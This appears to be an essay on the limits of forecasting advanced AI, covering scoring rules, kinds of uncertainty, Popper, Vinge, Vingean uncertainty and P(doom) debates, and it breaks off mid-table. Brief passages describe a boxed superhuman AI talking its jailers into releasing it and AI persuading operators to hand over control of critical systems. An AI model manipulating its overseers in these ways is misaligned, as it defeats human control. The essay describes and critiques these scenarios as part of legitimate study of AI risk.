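# How Far Advanced AI Can Be Forecast, and How Much Speculation Is Warranted

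## What people claim about future AI, and the kinds of uncertainty involved

Forecasting advanced AI means predicting what AI systems well beyond today's will be able to do, when people will build them, and how they will change society. AI researchers, economists, philosophers, professional forecasters and government analysts all make such forecasts, using methods that range from surveys and prediction markets to models that extrapolate the growth of computing power. Their answers differ widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organization RAND, report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. Estimates of catastrophic risk differ even more. Lohn (2026),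 in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a skeptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 0.1%, and a concerned group at 25%.

People disagree about whether evidence and better methods can reduce the uncertainty behind such numbers, or whether no amount of work will. If it cannot be reduced, someone who announces a 10% chance of disaster is claiming knowledge that nobody can have, and governments must find policies that do not depend on such estimates. If it can be reduced, the same 10% may be a rough first estimate, research to refine it is worth paying for, and waiting a year before deciding may be useful.

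### One claim in four forms

The claim "AI agents will do most clerical work by 2035" needs to be more precise before anyone can weigh evidence for it. An AI agent is a system that carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when firms build it into their ordinary work, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity or jobs. A researcher who expects AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right. "Will do" refers to use, so a more precise version is that at the end of 2035 agents will handle more than half of the filing, data entry, bookkeeping and scheduling that office workers handled in 2025.

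Stated flatly, this is an unconditional prediction. Whoever makes it needs evidence that agents will become reliable enough, that they will cost less than clerks, that the law will permit the change, and that firms will reorganize around them. The last condition is hard to judge from history. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, but that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. If clerks still do half the work when 2035 ends, the prediction was wrong, whichever condition failed. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) advises his colleagues not to make all-things-considered predictions of this kind.

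A more careful forecaster might give the outcome a probability of 35%. The evidence still has to cover the whole chain, but it can be incomplete, and the forecaster can weigh trends and past cases that conflict. A single outcome can refute a forecast of 0% or 100%, but not one of 35%, which allows for the possibility that agents take over the work and the possibility that they don't.

An example of a conditional claim is "If by 2030 agents do routine office work as reliably as an average clerk at half the cost, firms will hand most of it to them by 2035." Supporting it requires evidence about how firms, workers and regulators respond to a cheap substitute, but not evidence that agents will become that good. The claim is wrong if the condition is met and firms keep their clerks anyway. If the condition is never met, the claim is never tested, so conditional claims are safer to make but less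 informative. Lazar favors a still weaker version, which identifies features of a technology that make good or bad results more likely in a given setting. He argues that agents released into an economy of large platform companies would tend to concentrate power further, but he doesn't predict that they will. Sarma and colleagues want conditional questions because a decisionmaker who hears "20%" learns little about whether any particular action would change that probability.

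People can also use conditional claims to calculate an overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the 2030 condition a 70% chance, gives the handover a 50% chance if the condition holds, and rules out a handover otherwise. The overall probability of a handover is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. A colleague who gives the condition 50% and the handover 70% if it holds also arrives at 35%, despite disagreeing with both estimates. If agents do reach the threshold in 2030, the first forecaster should move to 50% and the colleague to 70%.

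The last kind of claim is that something is merely possible, such as "AI agents could do most clerical work by 2035." To support it, a speaker only has to describe a route that no known obstacle blocks. Lazar lists several possible futures for agents. They might stall for years because impressive demonstrations do not turn into dependable products, they might match a competent computer user, or they might surpass humans in every dimension. If people still did most clerical work in 2035, that would not refute the claim, because agents could still have been capable of taking it over. Refuting it would require an argument that something blocks every route, such as a chip shortage that factories could not make up in time. Possibility claims are therefore easy to make, although Lohn proposes grading them with measures of belief and plausibility.

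### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 35%, so forecasters judge probabilities over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% chance happen. The meteorologist Glenn Brier compared the two for 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He found that they were related but concluded that the forecaster should adjust his probability scale.

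Brier also gave a formula for grading each forecast, the first widely used scoring rule. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 35% for the clerical claim scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42 if the claim comes true and (0.35 − 0)² = 0.12 if it does not. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, where *q* is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened:

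Logarithmic score = −ln *q*

The same forecast scores −ln 0.35 = 1.05 if the claim comes true and −ln 0.65 = 0.43 if it does not.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 35% and says so expects a Brier penalty of 0.35 × 0.42 + 0.65 × 0.12, or about 0.23. Saying 0% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.35. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively. They add that proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. The choice of rule matters a good deal for rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% receive nearly equal Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, but logarithmic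 scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. The actual forecasts, which were high on some days and low on others, scored 0.19. Weather forecasters can collect thousands of such results, but the clerical claim will produce only one, at the end of 2035. Until then, anyone deciding whether to trust its author has to rely on that author's scores on questions that resolve sooner, and assume that the skill carries over.

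### Kinds of uncertainty

An estimate like the 35% usually starts from a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of a new one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished "risk" from "uncertainty". Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, as an insurer does with house fires. Under uncertainty they do not, usually because the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to form the group. Clerical work by AI agents looks like a case of uncertainty. The change should take decades if the right comparison is factory electrification but could take months if it is consumer software, and no statistical rule determines which comparison is right.

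Knight drew the line between risk and uncertainty less sharply than the definitions suggest. He thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any common element, and he listed "increased power of prediction" among the ways to reduce uncertainty. He also observed that the distinction does not affect how people act in a single case, because they express their opinion as odds and act on it as they would on any other odds.

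Ignorance goes a step beyond uncertainty, because nobody has listed the outcome that turns out to matter. Knight left room for it with a residual category of events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. An analyst who divides 100% among the listed futures of clerical work leaves no probability for one that nobody has described. Many policy writers use the broader term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that would supply them, or the list of possible outcomes.

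Uncertainty also differs by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even when people fully understand the process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second (it means head). Most real cases mix the two kinds. Lohn imagines an observer who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Which face lands up depends on chance, but the observer could learn what is on the other three faces by turning the die over. Lohn argues that epistemic uncertainty far outweighs aleatoric uncertainty in AI risk, because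 there is no history of repeated events from which to gather statistics.

If that is right, it seems to favor the movable boundary, because epistemic uncertainty is by definition reducible, but there are two complications. The first is that what counts as chance depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of data points that overlap when a learning system has one measurement of each point and separate cleanly when it has a second. The apparent noise came from missing information, so a limit that looks fixed may disappear when the data describe each case more fully.

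Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some uncertainty from lack of knowledge remains no matter how much more data of the same sort is collected. In Young's example, a coin is flipped and the result is hidden. An observer can collect results in two places, A and B, but all the data so far come from A, where every result is an independent coin flip unconnected to the hidden one. In B, the result always equals the hidden coin. A million more results from A would not help the observer predict a result in B, but a single result from B would reveal all the others there. If a small share of the data does come from B, and results there are informative but noisy, the number of observations required grows in inverse proportion to that share.

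Young's theorem is about statistical prediction, so it applies to the future of AI only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. Another year of test scores from closely supervised agents may not help an analyst predict what firms will do when an agent costs less than a clerk. The analyst could learn more from one insurance company that hands over its whole back office to agents than from all of those scores. Whether evidence can reduce our uncertainty about advanced AI therefore depends on which evidence we mean and whether anyone can get it in time. For many social effects, the informative cases will not exist until the technology is already in use.

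### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

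In the clerical case, a government could easily set rules on liability, retraining or the ownership of agents before offices depend on them, but it would not yet know which of these problems would become real. Ten years later, payroll figures might make that clear, but by then firms would have dismissed the staff who knew the old procedures and rebuilt their records around the agents. AI may also shorten the interval between these two stages. Lazar points out that companies that conduct or fund frontier AI research already own or control the computing systems that most sectors run on, so a new model can reach billions of people through a software update. He concedes that this is contentious, since research in other fields has often taken a long time to become products.

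Collingridge still saw ways to control technology without relying on better prediction. Genus and Stirling stress this part of his work, which citations of the dilemma tend to leave out. He advised governments to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices with low fixed costs, and to favor technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. Following this advice means losing economies of scale. He also thought that people could avoid big mistakes by studying similar past decisions about technology, even when they know little about how the new technology will work. This amounts to switching to a reference class of past decisions. Some later writers find his split between early and late too simple, because a technology and the society around it shape each other throughout, and they see room to intervene in the middle.

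### Positions in the dispute

Some people argue that part of the future is unknowable in principle because it depends on discoveries nobody has made or on minds that people cannot foresee. Critics of AI risk estimates say the estimates rest on too little evidence to justify policy, especially policy that restricts what people may do. Critics of speculative ethics, meaning ethical argument about technologies that do not exist and may never exist, say it treats imagined futures as if they were coming and distracts from present problems. Lazar argues that ethicists can work responsibly within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from current knowledge of AI and society. Advocates of forecasting argue that sharper questions, regular scoring and independent checks on models can extend the range of useful prediction.

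## Arguments that some of the future cannot be known in principle

A limit in principle is one that more data, faster computers and better-trained forecasters would not remove. Young's hidden coin is not such a limit, because one result from the right place reveals it. Several philosophers and futurists have argued that limits in principle do exist, either because the information a forecaster needs does not exist yet or because no human mind could use it.

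### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws of history and to foretell its next stages. The preface contains what he considered a strictly logical refutation. As quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, its core runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
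2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Popper's short defense was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, it would no longer have been a future discovery. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. In a longer argument, published in 1982, he claimed that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He inferred that no society can predict its own future knowledge. Using an AI system to make the predictions would not avoid the problem, because the system would be part of the society whose discoveries it was predicting.

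The argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects. What AI agents can do in 2035 depends largely on research results that nobody has yet, whereas the number of 40-year-olds that year depends mainly on people already alive.

The best reply is that the second premise confuses what a discovery will consist of with whether someone will make it. Justin Weinberg, in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, observes that futurists of the 1950s anticipated video calls. They could do this without knowing how engineers would build them. People can sometimes forecast the pace of discovery too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade. Most of that reduction came from many small improvements. Nobody could have listed them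 in advance, but someone who extrapolated the rate from the first few years would have come close to the actual reduction.

Popper argued that a trend, unlike a scientific law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, so it cannot support an unconditional prediction. He was right, but a trend can still support a conditional prediction, such as that efficiency will probably keep improving if funding, chips and the supply of researchers keep growing as they have.

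Popper wrote that his refutation still allows social theories to be tested by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered "If X takes place, then Y will take place" the normal form of a scientific prediction. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent, and human society is none of these. By this standard, the conditional claim about cheap, reliable office agents is legitimate, but the unconditional claim that agents will do most clerical work by 2035 is a prophecy.

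Forecasters who work with probabilities fall somewhere in between. The overall 35% for clerical work rested on a 70% chance that agents become good and cheap enough, which is itself a guess about future knowledge. Popper's argument shows that no law of history supplies that guess, but it doesn't rule out that 70% is better supported than 5%. His followers still disagree about how far his exception extends. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* disputes the view of Brett Hall, a Popperian, that all predictions involving people are prophecies. That view would rule out even the social experiments Popper recommended.

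### Vinge and the opaque wall

Popper's limit would apply if the next discoverers were ordinary people. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that a second limit would appear when they were not. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, forecast that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity. His argument can be set out as follows:

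1. Technology will produce minds more intelligent than ours.
2. Those minds will drive progress faster than people do, in part by creating still more intelligent minds.
3. The resulting change will be as radical as the one that separated humans from other animals.
4. At that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge had met the problem in his own work. When he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge reported that by 1993 more and more writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future".

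The fourth step does not fully follow from the third. In a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for technological optimists, Hal Finney took the comparison with animals literally and asked what insects can predict about people. He thought they could predict quite a lot, relative to what they can predict about anything. A butterfly flies away from large animals, and since some people try to catch butterflies, its instinct amounts to a successful forecast. Lice and cockroaches do even better. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

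Finney's reply counters the claim that we can know nothing about superhuman minds, but it isn't very reassuring. A butterfly's instincts prepare it for nets and hands but not for pesticides and plowed meadows, which have done butterflies far more harm. Those instincts also evolved through many generations of failures, whereas people trying to foresee the first superhuman minds have no failures to learn from.

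Vinge's own practice was milder than his slogan. In the same debate, he restated his claim to say that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, while joking that he had no business doing so. The 1993 essay also contains many forecasts about the period after superhuman intelligence arrives, for instance that superhuman minds will communicate at bandwidths far above speech and will copy and merge parts of themselves. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. The claim that progress will be "less understandable" is defensible, but Vinge gave no way to measure how much less.

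### Forecasting a stronger player

The AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is associated with a narrower and more rigorous version. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work for which he did much of the writing, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov:

1. Suppose a person could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
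2. That person could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves.
3. Therefore nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves.

This argument is valid except for very simple closed games such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play and nothing can play better than they do. It limits only the prediction of moves. Arbital explicitly rejects the further claim that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours, since Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win even though they could not predict its next move.

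Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of knowledge can be. Under the Elo system, if the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A gap of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 91 points. Someone who barely knows the rules can make this forecast from two numbers and be right about the total, while having no idea what will happen on move twelve of any game.

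Arbital uses a thought experiment to explain why predicting a game's outcome differs from predicting its moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer can give each a 5% probability and be perfectly calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer has the same expectations for either program's next move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that the move has an advantage the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer's forecast of the outcome therefore depends on knowing that Deep Blue selects its moves to win, which the move probabilities leave out.

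People can forecast an outcome without forecasting the path when many paths lead to it. In chess, many different games end in the same result, so mistakes about individual moves hardly matter. In other systems, small differences grow. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million. An error the width of an atom becomes a couple of centimeters, about the size of a disk. Even a superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce, so this limits what advanced AI could do as well as what people can forecast about it.

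The chess forecast also depends on the rules fixing what each player wants, both sides starting with equal forces, and the ratings summarizing many earlier games of the same kind. If the stronger player gives up a queen before the first move, the 0.91 no longer applies.

People often draw a stronger conclusion from this argument than it supports. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an introductory explainer, says we know that the smarter agent will achieve its goal, though we don't know how. Arbital makes the weaker claim that we become more confident of the outcome. The chess figures also fall short of certainty, since the weaker player still takes 9 points in a hundred. Vinge had reasoned in a similar way about locking up a superhuman AI. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in each week of theirs, and would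 sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that set it free, though he didn't know what the advice would be. This conclusion follows only if some advice would work on jailers who had been warned, and thinking speed alone does not establish that.

Few of the conditions that make the winner of a chess game predictable would hold in an open-ended contest between humanity and a superintelligence. There are no earlier contests to learn from, nobody knows what the system would want, and people would start with control of the power stations, the money and the law. Arbital gives a partial answer on goals. Someone who found a vast alien machine full of pipes and superconducting cables could tell that it moved energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Almost any goal requires resources, so we can form some general expectations about a system without knowing its goals. The argument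 therefore supports a conditional claim that a much more capable system would usually prevail over people in a conflict that skill can decide. We would need separate evidence to judge whether such a conflict will occur and whether skill would decide it.

The same caution applies to predictions that the Singularity itself must come. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that in 1983 Vinge claimed to be more certain of the event than of the technical process behind it. Like the chess forecast, his claim predicts a result without specifying how it will come about, but there is no equivalent of a chess rating to support it.

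### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Popper and Vinge were concerned with outcomes that people can name but not describe. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), study unawareness, the condition of someone who has never conceived of a possibility at all. In outline, the argument from unawareness to a limit on forecasting is:

1. To spread probabilities over the future, a forecaster needs a list of outcomes that includes everything that could happen.
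2. Nobody has conceived of some of the outcomes that advanced AI could have.
3. Nobody can weigh evidence for an outcome they have not conceived of.
4. Therefore nobody can justify a full spread of probabilities over the future of advanced AI.

The obvious repair is to add an entry called "something else", much like Knight's residual category, but this makes it unclear how to update on new evidence. For example, a forecaster might give 45% to AI agents stalling, 45% to their matching a competent office worker, and 10% to something else. A year of disappointing office trials follows. The forecaster judges that such a year had a 40% chance if agents are stalling and a 10% chance if they are on the way to matching people. The new probability of a stall also depends on how likely such a year was under "something else". If it was impossible, the probability of a stall rises to 0.18 / 0.225, or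 80%. If it was certain, the probability rises only to 0.18 / 0.325, or 55%. No fact can settle which likelihood is right, because "something else" doesn't describe a particular future.

The odds between the two listed futures are 4 to 1 either way, so the forecaster can still say which of them the evidence favors. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar rule, that the odds among old possibilities should stay the same when someone first thinks of a new one. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general rule, and they seem to be right. For example, an analyst might think firms are equally likely to keep their clerks or replace them, without ever having considered that insurers could refuse to cover an AI agent's mistakes. Just learning of that possibility should shift the analyst's odds toward firms keeping their clerks.

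A better reply is to ask questions whose answers cover every possible outcome. At the end of 2035, agents will either handle more than half of clerical work or they won't, and that includes futures nobody has imagined. Unimagined events still make the probability harder to estimate. Forecasters can allow for them by checking how often past forecasts of the same kind failed for reasons nobody had listed, and using those forecasts as a rough reference class for "something else". This allowance gets less reliable as the question gets broader and the date more distant. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written about unawareness and altruism, considers the extreme case. He argues that people who try to weigh all the consequences of an act over the whole future are left without determinate probabilities.

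### Cowen's radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a more practical lesson from the same kind of ignorance in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog he co-writes. His reasoning was:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring.
2. AI is a technological change of that order.
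3. So nobody can predict its medium-term or long-term results, although people can predict the short term imperfectly.
4. So "radical agnosticism" is the right attitude, and every specific scenario, including human extinction, is fairly unlikely.

The history in the first step is hard to dispute, and the third is a reasonable if sweeping inference from it, but the fourth is flawed. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We can't put the risk that it will kill everybody at 1% merely because that is one of a hundred reasons we can think of for its visit. The reasons are neither equally likely nor equally specific, and someone could lower the figure to 0.5% by inventing another hundred.

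Past cases don't settle the risk either. Alexander points out that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. By his account, a more intelligent human species has also arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The fossil record may not support this second series, but the estimate still depends mostly on the choice of reference class, as it did for clerical work.

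Alexander's own rule is no better. He holds that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Under that rule, the probabilities of three mutually exclusive statements, such as that the aliens are traders, missionaries or scientists, add up to 150%. Ignorance alone therefore justifies neither a low probability nor a middling one. Alexander's 33% for human extinction must come from particular arguments about AI, as he acknowledges when he says that a belief takes "epistemic work".

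Cowen is also less agnostic than he recommends. He expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms considerably, and he thinks it very likely that AI will upset most people's plans, which Weinberg, at Daily Nous, calls a bold prediction itself. Cowen's more useful observation is that people who discuss the future at length will drift toward pessimism. Destroying things is easier than building them, he argues, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which institutions adapt. If so, the number and fluency of the arguments for catastrophe are poor evidence of how likely it is. But this is a claim about bias, which researchers could test by checking whether long deliberation makes forecasts gloomier than events turn out to warrant.

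### Bounds without dates

Some statements about the distant future don't require forecasting discoveries. Genewein and colleagues argue that people can set an upper limit on what AI could achieve, though they doubt that anyone can reliably say when its progress will plateau or at what level. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Even such a system would face physical limits and limits on what any computation can do efficiently.

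Their theoretical ceiling uses a measure of intelligence that two of the co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. It scores an agent by its performance across all tasks that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

Score of agent π = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here μ is a task, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and *V*(π, μ) is the reward agent π can expect on it. An idealized agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach its score. AIXI also sets a minimum on the data any general learner needs, so even a superintelligence would have to observe the world to learn about it.

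Popper's argument does not apply to bounds of this sort because we already know them. A discovery in 2040 could overturn them only if the mathematics or physics behind them is mistaken. But they are loose. AIXI is the best agent on average over every computable task, yet a specialized system can beat it on a particular set of tests. The bounds are also so far above existing systems that they hardly narrow the range of possible capabilities in 2035 or even 2100. They are mainly useful against claims that AI could be omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody is justified in being certain that a superintelligence could cure aging, upload human brains or build structures around stars to capture their energy.

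The arguments from principle rule out many forecasts about AI agents in offices. If making agents reliable takes a breakthrough, a forecaster today cannot describe it. Nor can anyone describe step by step how an agent more capable than its managers would reorganize a company, or list all the side effects. This is a reason to doubt detailed scenarios offered as predictions, and a stronger reason the more steps they contain.

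The same forecaster can still say how firms would probably respond to a cheap and reliable substitute for clerks, and can estimate totals that many different paths would lead to. The forecaster can also give a probability for a yes-or-no question, provided that it includes some allowance for surprises. Popper, Vinge and the work on unawareness allow all of these claims, but don't show that any of them is accurate.

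## The case that AI risk probabilities cannot justify policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has yet given a good reason to believe any particular figure for the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct. Their claim is more modest than those of Popper and Vinge, who argued about what nobody could ever know. Narayanan and Kapoor call their argument empirical and accept that better evidence could in theory defeat it, though they doubt that such evidence will appear.

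They object only when a government relies on extinction forecasts to restrict what people may do, for example by stopping developers from releasing models that anyone can download. They do not object to forecasting extinction as research, or to companies using such forecasts in their own planning. People harmed by a government restriction can fairly ask what the forecast behind it is based on. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence and ignore the 80%.

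Such probabilities are now called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

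### Where a probability could come from

A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting similar past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the skeptic to trust an experienced person's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for the risk of human extinction from AI.

For car insurance, the choice of reference class may change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that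 none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main sources of uncertainty. Scott Alexander's two series of past cases support their argument, since one pointed to a risk near zero and the other to a risk near 100%.

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid ending a civilization, although nobody has observed that either. Records of thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and scientists extend this relationship to impacts too large and rare to have been observed. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The extended curve then gives the frequency of impacts above that threshold. Scientists can trust the extension because large and small asteroids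 obey the same physics.

A large data set is not enough without a process of that kind behind it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular curve called a power law, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the extrapolation runs over seven more. The slope of the curve also varied between 1.5 and 3 over time, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion. For AI there are far fewer deaths to fit a curve to, and those deaths would involve today's systems, not the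 ones people worry about.

Theory offers little more. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, then make further assumptions about how much that is. Even if they are right, their result helps estimate only what it takes to build AGI, not whether people would lose control of it.

Even a good model of the risk would not remove the need for guesswork. Suppose a model put the risk at 1 in a million, but there was a 1% chance that the model was wrong, and the risk in that case was 1%. The overall risk would be about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it would come from the two guesses about the model's failure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that forecasters must include doubts of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who follows his advice will end up with a guess, because no model can supply the probability that it is itself mistaken.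 Asteroid forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the guess is added to a calculation that AI forecasters mostly lack.

The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. The most careful exercise of this kind that Narayanan and Kapoor knew of was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and had them spend months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction still differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Any thoughtful person could have come up with almost everything in their written rationales. For example, participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers run faster in the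 cold, or look for resources in space and leave people alone.

titotal draws attention to a more embarrassing result from the same institute. Members of the public, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, gave a median answer of 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. These were not experts, and the examples must have pulled some of them down, just as the percentage format may have pulled the earlier answers up. Still, people who had an estimate in mind would have given roughly the same one both times.

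### Whether a track record would expose exaggeration

A good enough track record can make up for a missing explanation, so people may trust the next call from a forecaster who has called dozens of elections correctly. But Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that scoring forecasts cannot reveal whether a forecaster systematically exaggerates rare risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that exaggerating very small probabilities can be "simply empirically undetectable". They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never goes below 1%, so G gives a 1-in-a-million event a 1% chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

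The calculation is worth redoing. Call G's floor *q*, here 0.01. G does worse than F only on events whose true probability *p* is below *q*, and on those G's expected extra penalty is

Brier: (*q* − *p*)²

Logarithmic: *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the two forecasters agree, the gap between their scores is tiny: *q*³/3 per forecast for the Brier score and about *q*²/4 for the logarithmic score. Luck makes the scores vary a great deal, with a variance per forecast of about 0.04 for the Brier score and 0.25 for the logarithmic score.

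In Narayanan and Kapoor's version, F and G forecast different sets of events, so each average contains its own luck. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of forecasts each must make is

*N* = 2 × 1.645² × variance / gap²

This comes to about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Their own figures, 1/*q*⁴ and 1/*q*⁶, are rough orders of magnitude and, if anything, too low for their setup.

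But tournaments normally ask all forecasters the same questions, which cancels most of the luck. Whenever the true probability is above 1%, F and G give the same answer, so they receive the same score whatever happens. Only the variance of the difference between their scores matters, and that is about *q*²/4 for the logarithmic score and *q*⁴/3 for Brier. The factor of 2 also disappears from the formula, because there is now one series of differences instead of two separate averages.

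| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
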